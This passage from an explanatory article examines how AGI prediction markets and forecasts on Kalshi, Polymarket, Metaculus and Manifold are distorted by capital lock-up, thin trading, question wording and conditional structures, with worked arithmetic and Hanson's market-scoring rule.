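for a share that pays a dollar in T years. Suppose that a No share is certain to pay in three years and the trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere. The share is worth 1 / 1.05³, or 86 cents. If it is 98% certain to pay, it is worth 85 cents. Since a Yes and a No share together are worth a dollar, the Yes share can stay at 14 or 15 cents when almost everyone thinks the event will not happen. A newspaper would report this as a 14% or 15% chance.

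The distortion grows with the time to the deadline, so on a ladder of deadlines it looks like a forecast. If traders wanted a return of 5% a year, the Yes prices for the three deadlines could have stood at about 4, 8 and 17 cents even if everyone had known on 3 April that OpenAI would never announce AGI. The ordinary calculation would turn these prices into a hazard of almost 5% a year, all of it due to the return traders want for waiting.

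At mid-range prices, buyers of Yes and buyers of No both want a discount because their money is locked up. When Yes for the last deadline costs 44 cents, a trader who wants 5% a year should buy Yes only if they think the chance is above 53%, and No only if they think it is below 33%. Between those figures, they do better to stay out. The table gives this range for each April price, both for traders who want 5% a year and for those who want only 2%.

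| OpenAI announces AGI | Price | No reason to trade, at 5% a year | No reason to trade, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 12% to 16% | 14% to 15% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 19% to 28% | 23% to 27% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 33% to 53% | 40% to 47% |

(The upper limits are slightly too high, because an early announcement would let holders of Yes collect early. Holders of No always have to wait for the deadline.)

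If traders at the bottom of the 5% ranges set all three prices, the hazard from 2027 to 2029 was about 9% a year, not 13%.

The 2% column matters because Kalshi pays interest on the money behind open positions, at a rate it can change. A trader who wants a 5% return and receives 3% from Kalshi needs only about 2% more from the contract. Polymarket historically paid nothing on most locked-up money, but later introduced rewards of 4% a year for holding positions in selected long-running markets. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes both policies. Lock-up should therefore distort Kalshi's prices for distant deadlines less than similar prices on a site that pays no interest.

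Locking up money also weakens arbitrage. If a pair of shares pays at least a dollar in two years, a trader who wants 5% a year will buy it only for less than about 91 cents. The April 2028 price could therefore have been 9 cents above the July price, rather than 3, before such a trader had a clear reason to act. For contracts that end in 2029, the margin in April was about 17 cents. Interest reduces these margins, and the possibility of a two-dollar payout gives some traders a reason to act sooner.

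Expectations about AI could themselves affect contract prices by changing interest rates. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that economists would expect explosive growth, if it were close, to show up in real interest rates. If annual rates rose from 5% to 8%, the value of a No share certain to pay a dollar in three years would fall from 86 cents to 79. The matching Yes price could then rise by 7 cents even if nobody had changed their mind about what OpenAI would announce. People who expect AGI soon may also prefer to invest in AI companies, where the possible gains are larger than a dollar a share.

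### How much of the bias comes from waiting

Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. Very few traders can have believed there was a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Gebele and Matthes point out that a buyer at that price would earn about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, an ordinary return on savings.

To measure this effect more generally, Gebele and Matthes collected Polymarket contracts from before 2026 in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days. They took the highest prices at each length of time before settlement, assumed that these shares were almost certain to pay out, and treated the gap below a dollar as the cost of waiting. The gap amounted to an average return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they chose the highest prices.

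They then checked whether the cost of waiting could explain a known bias. Shares priced at 90 cents or more paid out more than their price, and the difference grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days until settlement. Correcting the prices for the cost of waiting reduced that growth by 48%, 60% or 88%, again depending on the choice of highest prices. When they estimated the cost from one group of events and applied it to another, the reductions were 56% to 93%.

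The estimate of about half is safer to rely on than the 88% figure, which comes from the 6.9% return. That return is more likely to include doubt about the outcome as well as the cost of waiting. The researchers also excluded markets where a near-certain price later reversed sharply, so the remaining shares look safer than they did to buyers. Only about 8% of the observations in their main accuracy comparison were more than 180 days from settlement, so applying the results to a contract that ends in 2030 is a long extrapolation.

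The correction also did little for overall accuracy, because most of the error in a distant forecast comes from not knowing what will happen. For contracts more than 180 days away, it reduced the gap between prices and actual frequencies by 20% on the researchers' measure, but total forecasting error by only 0.6%.

In the same research, prices for near-certain outcomes stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as they should if interest payments have an effect. The sites also differ in their users, fees and questions, so interest may not fully explain the difference.

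The bias predates both sites. Page and Clemen (2013) studied Intrade, a former prediction market, and found that contracts far from closing were priced too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Near the close, prices did not differ significantly from how often the outcomes occurred. According to a summary by Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen also explained how the delay before payment could cause this pattern.

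Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Waiting cannot explain these losses, because the study used prices from the last ten days before contracts closed, when locking up money costs almost nothing. The researchers can reproduce the pattern by assuming that traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small chances. Both would raise the price of an AGI contract that is unlikely to pay. If OpenAI makes no announcement and the 2026 contract falls below 10 cents in its final weeks, it will be in the price range where Kalshi's buyers have done worst.

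Lock-up alone cannot explain Polymarket's 12% price in June either. A buyer of No at 88 cents would have earned almost 14% in seven months if OpenAI made no announcement, far more than the money would have earned in interest elsewhere. Some traders must have seen a real chance of an announcement, or of a dispute over one. Others may not have found the market worth their time.

### How much money moves these prices

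Kalshi's OpenAI series had a total volume of about $810,000 by 8 June 2026. That is far more than the median of $8,982 for a Kalshi contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data, which end in April 2025. But it is very little for a question that journalists quote as a forecast of AGI. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week of December 2025.

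Polymarket's contract was much smaller. In June, Struct counted 504 traders and $78,000 in total volume since it opened. The 25 most recent entries in its trade list covered about six days and totaled less than $300, even with some trades counted twice. The largest was for $104. Yes traded between 11.5 and 13.5 cents throughout, so the price looked stable, but hardly anyone was trading. On one day in May, Orrery recorded $10 of trading.

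Struct also put the contract's liquidity, the value of standing offers, at $9,139. If that figure covers both sides of the market, a trader with a few thousand dollars could have accepted every offer on one side and moved the price almost anywhere. A few hundred dollars would probably have moved it by several points.

Changing the displayed price can cost even less on Kalshi. The site shows the price of the last trade, and in mid-March the bid and ask for the 2030 deadline were 43 and 48 cents. If the last trade had been at 43, someone could have raised the displayed chance of AGI by 5 points by buying a single share for 48 cents.

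A lasting price change costs more, because the buyer has to buy all the shares offered at each price along the way. The amount offered can vary widely from one price to the next. In an inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues use as an example, buyers could get only $33.60 worth of Yes shares at 32 cents, but another $3,336 worth at 33 cents.

Traders normally correct a price that someone has pushed too far, but a distant deadline gives them little reason to. Suppose an enthusiast had moved the 2030 contract from 44 to 54 cents on 3 April, and another trader was sure the right probability was 44%. That trader could buy No for 46 cents and expect it to pay 56 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents. If the trader had to hold the share until the end of 2029, the expected return would be about 5.4% a year before fees and Kalshi's interest, with a 44% chance of losing the whole stake.

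## Forecasts of the year AGI arrives on Metaculus and Manifold

On Metaculus, forecasters answer the question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" by spreading their probability over every date up to the end of 2199. Readers can then work out the forecast chance of AGI by any deadline in that range, including deadlines that no exchange offers, whereas Kalshi's contracts cover only a few.

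### Reading a deadline off a curve

A Metaculus forecaster enters a curve giving the chance that the AI system will have arrived by each date. The site summarises the curve by the dates at which that chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. The entry form in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* also lets forecasters blend several weighted curves, which suits someone who thinks AI will either advance very fast or stall for decades. Any probability left after the last date covers "much later or never". For general AI, this was 1.7% in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

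Metaculus combines forecasts into a community prediction based on their median, with more weight on recent forecasts. If five equally recent forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 95%, the median is 40%. It would still be 40% if the last forecaster went up to 99%. In a market, that forecaster could push the price up by buying more Yes shares. A very confident forecaster therefore has less influence on Metaculus than in a market, even when they know something the others don't.

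Metaculus scores forecasters on how much probability they put near the true date. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets a baseline score of zero. The best possible baseline score on a date question is 183 and the worst is −230, so a confident forecaster can lose more points than they can gain.

In June 2026, Metaculus had a 25% chance of general AI by 20 March 2029 and a 50% chance by February 2033. The first day of 2030 is 287 days into the roughly 1,428 days between those dates. If the chance rises evenly over that period, the probability before 2030 is

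25 + 25 × 287 / 1,428 ≈ 30%

A constant hazard rate would give 31%, so the assumption hardly matters here. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 46% on 8 June. Both numbers could be reasonable, because OpenAI can announce AGI without passing any test. By late October, the 25% date on Metaculus had moved to 26 March 2028 and the median to 8 November 2030. The same calculation then gives about a 42% chance before 2030.

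Manifold also has date-valued questions, but its traders buy shares in individual years. In *AGI When?*, which has about 1,100 traders, the last year is 2049, and traders treat it as "2049 or later". The headline date is an average of the years, weighted by their prices, although the description says the market should find the median. One trader noticed that the headline was 2031 while the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier.

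A few distant years can make the average forecast much later than the median. With a 60% chance of 2028 and a 40% chance of 2040, the median is 2028 but the average is almost 2033, a year with no chance. The Information reported in December 2025 that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If 2036 was actually the average shown in a market's headline, the median was probably earlier.

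### Four definitions of the same milestone

The questions on the two sites differ a lot in what a system has to do.

| Question | What the system must do | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test, a maths exam and a language test, and play a video game | A tested and publicly announced system |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Pass a harder Turing test, exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car | A tested and publicly announced system |
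| Manifold, AGI before a given year | Any intellectual task a human can do | Moderators' judgement |
| Manifold, Hendrycks score | Score above 95% across ten mental abilities | A published score for a model that customers can use |

In a Turing test, judges chat with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists the other requirements for weakly general AI as a score of at least 600 on the maths part of the SAT, a good result on the Winograd Challenge (a set of language comprehension problems), and the ability to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. One unified system must do all of this without excessive training data.

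Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the Metaculus question, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. An AI that could do every office job would not count if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the model.

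The criteria could also be too easy. All the tasks are short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to run a six-month project. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* give something like this a 76% chance, but only seven people have traded, and the answer depends on how the question's creator feels about the winning system.

Resolution also depends on someone running the tests. Traders on *AGI When?* doubted that anyone had a suitable Turing test planned, and some pointed out that companies have little reason to train a model to pass as human. In a 2025 study that one of them linked, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. AI could therefore have the required abilities for years before either Metaculus question resolves.

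Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* resolves Yes if someone creates and publicly announces a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It has no list of tests. One trader asked whether "a human being" meant an average person, an expert or the best in the world, and the rule doesn't settle this. Every year up to "before 2048" has a separate contract with the same wording, and together the contracts form a deadline ladder.

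The person who wrote these contracts later left the site, and moderators took over. Since November 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, they have first checked another Manifold market on the specific year AGI arrives. If that market resolves No for the contract's year and all earlier years, the contract resolves No. If it resolves Yes, the moderators still examine the details before they decide. This additional review should lower the price of a Yes.

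### One word that moves the forecast by a year

Manifold's most precise AGI series uses a definition from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who score models on ten equally weighted abilities. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a score above 95% from a model that outside customers can use. The researchers or a credible third party must announce the score within six months of the model's release.

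The ten abilities count equally, so a model that can't store long-term memories could score at most 90%. A total above 95% requires more than 50% on every ability.

The title asks "by which years", and most people would take "by 2027" to include 2027. The rule says otherwise, since a year resolves Yes only if it lies after the release. In October 2025 a trader asked, and the creator confirmed that "by" means "before". If a company releases AGI on 1 July 2027, the 2027 contract resolves No. These were the prices in December 2025:

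| Contract | Price | Easy to misread as | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2026 |
| 2028 | 19% | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2027 |
| 2029 | 30% | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2028 |
| 2030 | 44% | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2029 |
| 2032 | 60% | By the end of 2032 | By the end of 2031 |

A reader who thinks "by 2029" includes 2029 might take the 30% from the contract labelled 2029 as the chance of AGI by the end of that year, when the right figure is 44%. The same mistake would move the median from autumn 2030 to autumn 2031.

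These prices are weak evidence. The Manifold series had only 11 traders, and the 2027 price fell from 19% to 12% between October and December on about 2,000 mana of trading across all the contracts.

### How the forecasts have moved

Metaculus' medians have changed by years at a time, in both directions. All but the last row of this table are history.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
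|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| By late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In the first big shift, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about ten years earlier between 2021 and the end of 2024. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. Forecasts for more demanding milestones were still much later in January 2024, when AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* found dates between 2031 and 2038 for human-level AI.

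The forecast date for AGI then moved three years later between February and October 2025. One Manifold trader blamed fading hype, arguing that expectations had been very high after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and fell as people used new models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Another trader objected that the price on Manifold had already dropped before o3 came out in April 2025.

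The median forecast date can move later even when forecasters have learned nothing new. If they always give AGI the same chance of arriving in the coming month, the median stays the same distance away, so it moves one day later each day. In October 2025, the median for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 17 October 2027. By June 2026, it had moved about eight months later. About the same amount of time had passed, so forecasters may not have become any more pessimistic.

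The next change was real, with the general AI median shifting earlier by more than two years between June and late October 2026. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September may have contributed, but the two readings are too far apart in time to tie the change to a single event.

Prices on Manifold's yearly AGI contracts fell sharply between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The table shows the spring 2026 prices of the 2027 contract, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* next to the prices that April 2025 trading implied for a year later, assuming no AGI and no other news in the meantime.

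| AGI before | April 2025 | Spring 2026 if nothing had happened | Spring 2026, actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| 2028 | 34% | 28% | 15% |
| 2029 | 52% | 48% | 29% |

The passing of time explains only a small part of the fall in the later two contracts. A trader suggested that people had realised the creator was gone and that moderators would be more conservative about a Yes. That probably mattered, but it can't be the whole story, because general AI also moved years further away on Metaculus, where nothing similar had happened. The April 2025 prices may have been unusually high as well. Earlier that month, the 2028 contract had been at 25%, according to a previous version of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*

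### Why the two sites disagree

In the second quarter of 2026, the three main series gave very different chances for the same deadlines.

| AGI before | Metaculus, weakly general | Manifold | Metaculus, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 27% | 3% | under 25% |
| 2028 | 43% | 15% | under 25% |
| 2029 | 54% | 29% | just under 25% |

Most of the difference between the columns makes sense given the criteria. Passing a short list of tests is easier than being able to do every intellectual task, and a robot that can build model cars is an extra requirement that Manifold's question doesn't have.

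The 27% for weakly general AI before 2027 is harder to accept. In June, the cumulative probability on the Metaculus curve reached 25% by 11 November, less than five months away, but took another 19 months to reach 50%. Forecasters may have thought that existing models could pass and that somebody might run the tests at any moment. Old forecasts could also be responsible, since a person who entered a curve years ago and never updated it may still have probability on dates that have passed. Recency weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and nobody on Metaculus makes money by correcting it.

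The participants also differ, and those on Manifold include three instances of Claude Opus 4.6, which trade under the name CalibratedGhosts. In a comment on the 2027 contract, they cited their own limitations, such as having to rebuild their working memory from notes, as evidence against AGI by then.

### What a trader gains by correcting a distant price

Capital lock-up discourages corrections even more on Manifold than on Kalshi, because the reward is only mana. In April 2025, the contract on AGI before 2035 stood at 74%. A trader who thought the right figure was 60% could expect to gain only about 4.5% a year by buying No. The trader could instead use the same mana on dozens of short-term questions before it resolved. CalibratedGhosts reported success trading mispriced weather markets, which usually settle within days.

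Small contradictions between prices can persist when correcting them earns little and takes years. In April 2025, a bet on AGI before 2038 cost 79 mana and a bet on AGI before 2039 cost 78. Arbitrage between them guaranteed a profit of only one mana, after a wait of up to 14 years.

Traders have a reason to trade distant contracts because they can sell early if others come to share their view. Their profit then depends on what other traders will think in a few months, so predicting a surge in hype can be as profitable as predicting when AGI will arrive.

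A market on AGI has a further difficulty if AGI might kill everyone. AI Impacts notes that markets cannot reward a correct prediction when the predicted event prevents the payout. Suppose traders see a 40% chance of AGI by a deadline, and a one-in-four chance that nobody would be left to collect if it came. Only the cases in which someone can collect matter to a trader, so the price should be

(0.40 × 0.75) / (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60) = 0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 33%

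The price is 7 points too low even though every trader puts the probability at 40%. One Manifold user extended this reasoning to argue that No was the only sensible bet, because mana would be worthless if AGI arrived. Real money and Metaculus points have the same problem. A milder version applies if AGI makes everyone so rich that the winnings no longer matter.

Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, and that it beat every other prediction market on the 2022 US midterm elections. This is good evidence of accuracy, and people evidently do forecast carefully for mana, the site's play money. But Manifold is only about five years old, so nobody can yet check how accurate its prices are ten years ahead.

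Metaculus has a longer record, but its forecasts have been less accurate on AI than on other subjects. In one comparison, its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.210 on yes-or-no AI questions and 0.127 on all questions. A perfect score is zero and answering 50% every time earns 0.25, so the AI forecasts were only slightly better than guessing.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

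The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes forecasts by named researchers who model how AI could speed up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that the forecast dates had hardly changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) moved them much earlier.

The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median forecast for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027.

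The group forecasts specific milestones, neither of which exactly matches a question on Metaculus or Manifold, though news reports could easily turn these forecasts into "AGI in 2027". The table also includes LEAP, an expert panel, with its definition and forecast as given in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI predictions.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
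| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| LEAP's AGI | Better than top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
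| Metaculus' general AI | Turing test, exams, programming and a model car | Under 25% before 2028, median of November 2030 |

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a fairer comparison than a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could be useless at law or medicine and so need not be AGI. It sets a higher standard for office work than Metaculus does, but the AI Futures researchers gave it a higher probability of arriving before 2028 than Metaculus forecasters gave general AI. Metaculus's robot requirement explains some of the gap. The Metaculus figure also predates the METR report, and the AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI, a possibility Metaculus forecasters have to allow for.

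LEAP's median is more than 20 years later, and the wording can't explain the gap, because LEAP's definition is fairly close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and, if anything, easier to meet. LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May, before the METR report, and some members would presumably give earlier dates now. But Lifland revised by only about three years, so most of the gap must be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

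Others read the same evidence more cautiously. TheZvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

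By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether AI research has sped up as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, but an exchange would still struggle to settle a contract on their first milestone. The milestone depends on which of two research teams a company would prefer, and no company is likely to fire all its human researchers to reveal its preference.

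## Conditional questions about AGI

Many forecasts about AGI are conditional. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, for example, holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. A prediction market can handle a condition by refunding all trades if it isn't met. It can also offer ordinary contracts on the condition and on the condition and outcome together, so that dividing the second price by the first gives the conditional probability. Other contracts cover which of two events will come first, but their prices are not conditional probabilities.

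### Refunding and dividing

The earlier example was a conditional market on whether US unemployment will pass 10% within a year if OpenAI announces AGI before 2030. A trader who buys Yes at 30 cents gets the 30 cents back if there is no announcement. The trader can make or lose money only if there is an announcement, so the price is the implied probability of high unemployment given an announcement.

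An exchange can produce the same number without refunds. Suppose it sells a contract on the announcement for 40 cents, and a "both" contract, which pays only if OpenAI announces AGI and unemployment then passes 10%, for 12 cents. The conditional probability is 12 / 40, or 30%. (Dividing an earlier GPT-6 deadline by a later one was a special case, in which the earlier contract was already the "both" contract.)

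The two methods must give the same price because a trader can build the refunded share out of ordinary ones. One "both" share costs 12 cents, and three-tenths of a No share on the announcement costs 18 cents, at 60 cents a share. The bundle costs 30 cents and pays the same as the refunded share in every outcome.

| What happens | Refunded Yes share, 30 cents | Bundle, 30 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, then unemployment above 10% | $1 | $1 |
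| Announcement, unemployment stays lower | $0 | $0 |
| No announcement | 30 cents | 30 cents |

If the refunded market rises to 35 cents and the other prices don't change, a trader can buy a No share there for 65 cents, a "both" share for 12 cents, and 0.35 of a No share on the announcement for 21 cents, for a total of 98 cents.

| What happens | Refunded No | "Both" | 0.35 of No on the announcement | Total |
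|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, then unemployment above 10% | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Announcement, unemployment stays lower | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| No announcement | $0.65 | $0 | $0.35 | $1 |

If the refunded market is instead priced too low, at 25 cents, the trader buys one Yes share in it, one No share on "both" and a quarter of a Yes share on the announcement. Together these cost $1.23 and always pay $1.25.

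Both trades earn 2 cents from a 5-cent gap, because the profit is the gap multiplied by the probability of the condition. At Polymarket's 0.05 rate, fees on the first trade would be 2.1 cents, which is more than the profit. If the announcement had a 5% chance, the same gap would earn a quarter of a cent before fees. Arbitrage therefore does very little to correct conditional prices when the condition is unlikely.

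Refunds also complicate selling early. Manifold's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), an essay by the user Bolton Bailey, describes a trader who buys, sells at a profit, then withdraws and spends the money. If the condition then fails, the site has to undo both trades and recover a profit the trader has already spent. Sites therefore have to hold back such profits until they know whether the condition came true.

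Bailey's alternative is to sell a separate share in each combination of condition and result. Someone who buys 100 refunded shares at 30 cents and sells them at 40 makes $10 if OpenAI announces AGI and nothing otherwise, the same payoff as ten Yes shares on the announcement. With separate shares, the trader actually owns those ten Yes shares and can sell them immediately for about $4.

### Which comes first

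Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the definition of AGI that requires a score above 95% across ten mental abilities. Each event on the list resolves Yes if it happens before a company first releases such a system to outside customers. These were the prices in December 2025:

| Event | Chance that it comes before AGI |
|---|---|
| A public model scores above 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, without tools | 64% |
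| Anthropic activates ASL-4, a strict level of its safety rules | 61% |
| METR or a similar body judges an AI system able to sustain itself indefinitely | 54% |
| A public model scores above 65% on the same exam | 50% |
| US unemployment passes 10% | 48% |
| Anthropic activates ASL-5, the next level up | 46% |
| US growth passes 6% for two quarters in a row, mainly because of AI | 34% |
| OpenAI announces AGI in the sense that matters for its Microsoft agreement | 24% |

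The price of a question such as "Will high unemployment come before AGI?" depends on the yearly chance of each event relative to the other. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and high unemployment a 5% chance, and neither affects the other, unemployment comes first about 5 times in 15, or a third of the time. The answer would still be about a third if the yearly chances were 1% and 0.5%, so the price doesn't indicate when either event will happen. It also doesn't measure AGI's effect on unemployment, since the question resolves No if high unemployment comes after AGI.

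Manifold's deadline ladder, a set of yearly contracts on the same definition of AGI, implied about a 16% chance of AGI each year from 2028 to 2031. At that rate, unemployment would need about a 15% chance each year of passing 10% to have a 48% chance of doing so before AGI. That is far too high for ordinary recessions to explain, so it makes sense only if traders expected AI to displace a great many workers before it met the definition.

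More likely, hardly anyone had thought about the number. Seven people had traded on the whole page, for a total of 270 mana, and several prices were close to 50%. The last event has since become almost impossible, because OpenAI and Microsoft ended their AGI agreement in April 2026.

Because six months are allowed for announcing a score, the order of events can be misleading at first. If a company releases a model in January and testers announce a score of 96% in May, AGI counts as having arrived in January. A question about whether an event in March came before AGI would resolve No, although in March it would have looked like a Yes. If AGI never arrives, it is unclear whether an event that does happen came "before" it.

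Similar questions on Metaculus have many more forecasters. On one, 92 forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading, the copying of a human mind onto a computer, will happen before AGI. On another, 85 forecasters gave a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI. The second outcome includes the first, so its probability must be at least as high. The two forecasts satisfy this ordering rule and imply a 4% chance that mind uploading first happens in the five years after AGI.

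### AI conditions on Manifold and Metaculus

Small changes in wording decide whether a question is conditional. Manifold's *Markets by Interrobang*, one user's list of markets from June 2026, includes "Will ASI be achieved less than a year after continual learning?" ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, and continual learning is the ability to keep learning after training ends. The market stood at 33%, with 12 traders and a volume of 657 mana. If continual learning never arrives, the market could refund trades, which would make 33% a conditional probability, or resolve No, which would make it the chance that continual learning arrives and ASI follows within a year. Under the No rule, someone who gave continual learning a 60% chance should infer a 55% chance that ASI would follow within a year of it (33 / 60).

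Metaculus avoids the ambiguity by asking how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The question's 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months and a 25% chance of less than 8.5 months. If the probability is spread evenly between those two points, the chance of superintelligence within a year of weakly general AI is about 30%. This is close to Manifold's 33%, but the two forecasts measure time from different milestones.

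The same Manifold user asks whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2028 "conditional on it centrally being an LLM", a large language model like those behind today's chatbots. With only one trader and 50 mana traded so far, the price was 48%, well above the 28.8% on Kalshi's plain contract for that deadline. The price may be higher because AGI should come sooner if LLMs are enough to reach it. But the condition is about a system that does not exist yet. If 2028 begins without an announcement, nobody will know whether OpenAI's eventual AGI will be an LLM, so it will be unclear whether the market should resolve No or refund its trades.

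In a conditional pair on Metaculus, forecasters answer the same question twice, once assuming that another question resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) calls the question that sets the condition the parent and the one that depends on it the child. Metaculus scores only the forecasts made for the parent's actual outcome and annuls the rest. The parent has to be a yes-or-no question, but the child's answer can also be a number or a date.

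One pair of Metaculus questions was about when AGI would arrive, depending on whether three AI labs would constrain capabilities before 2026. The median date from 15 forecasters was 16 May 2030 if the labs did and 15 April 2028 if they didn't. The parent question, about whether the labs would do so, resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast. The two-year gap between the dates was the most interesting part of the answer, but it can't be scored because only the 2028 forecast can be checked when AGI arrives.

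Readers can check conditional forecasts against each other even when nobody can score them. An event's overall probability is the average of its probability if the condition is met and its probability if it isn't, weighted by the chance of each case. If the condition has a 20% chance of being met, and the event has a 30% chance if it is met and a 10% chance if it isn't, the overall probability must be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%. The overall probability must lie between the two conditional probabilities, however likely the condition is.

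The prices on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* are barely consistent with one another. They estimate the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100 under different conditions. In May 2026, the price was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, which puts the overall chance between 5% and 13%. The price was 45% if someone shuts down an AI system before 2050 for seeking power and 13% if nobody does, which puts the overall chance between 13% and 45%. Both ranges can hold only if the overall chance is 13%, the revenue is certain to keep doubling, and such a shutdown is certain not to happen. Two people had traded on the page. The unconditional version of the question on Metaculus, lbiii's *AI extinction before 2100* (2024), stood at 2% in October 2025.

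For its study *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with excellent records, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. Eight expert forecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate how much each answer would be expected to shift a forecast of extinction. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The panel was small, but the result suggests that forecasting sites could choose much better questions. A 2024 Metaculus question series, also called *Conditional Trees*, pairs four of the study's questions with the one about extinction.

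### Hanson's market maker

An order book works badly with only a few traders, because an offer on one particular combination of events may wait months for somebody to take the other side. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed an alternative in which a program always offers to trade and adjusts its prices after each purchase. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) sets out the mathematics.

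Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the number of shares that the program has sold in each possible outcome. The cost function is

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of the first outcome is e^(q₁/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets, and likewise for the others, so the prices always add up to a dollar. The market's sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, each trade moves the prices less.

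The unemployment example has three relevant outcomes, and b can be $100. Buying 100 "both" shares from the program costs $18.75. The purchase raises the price of "both" from 12 to 27 cents, but also the implied chance of an announcement from 40% to 50%, even if the buyer has no opinion about OpenAI. Hanson's program can instead make a purely conditional trade.

| | Before | After buying 100 "both" shares | After a conditional trade |
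|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, then unemployment above 10% | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| Announcement, unemployment stays lower | 28% | 23% | 20% |
| No announcement | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of an announcement | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of high unemployment given an announcement | 30% | 54% | 50% |

The conditional trader in the last column thinks that high unemployment is 50% likely after an announcement. The trade moves 8 points from the second outcome to the first, so the two still add up to 40. The trader's gain or loss in each outcome is b times the logarithm of the new price divided by the old one:

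- high unemployment after an announcement: 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.12), a gain of $51.08
- lower unemployment after an announcement: 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.28), a loss of $33.65
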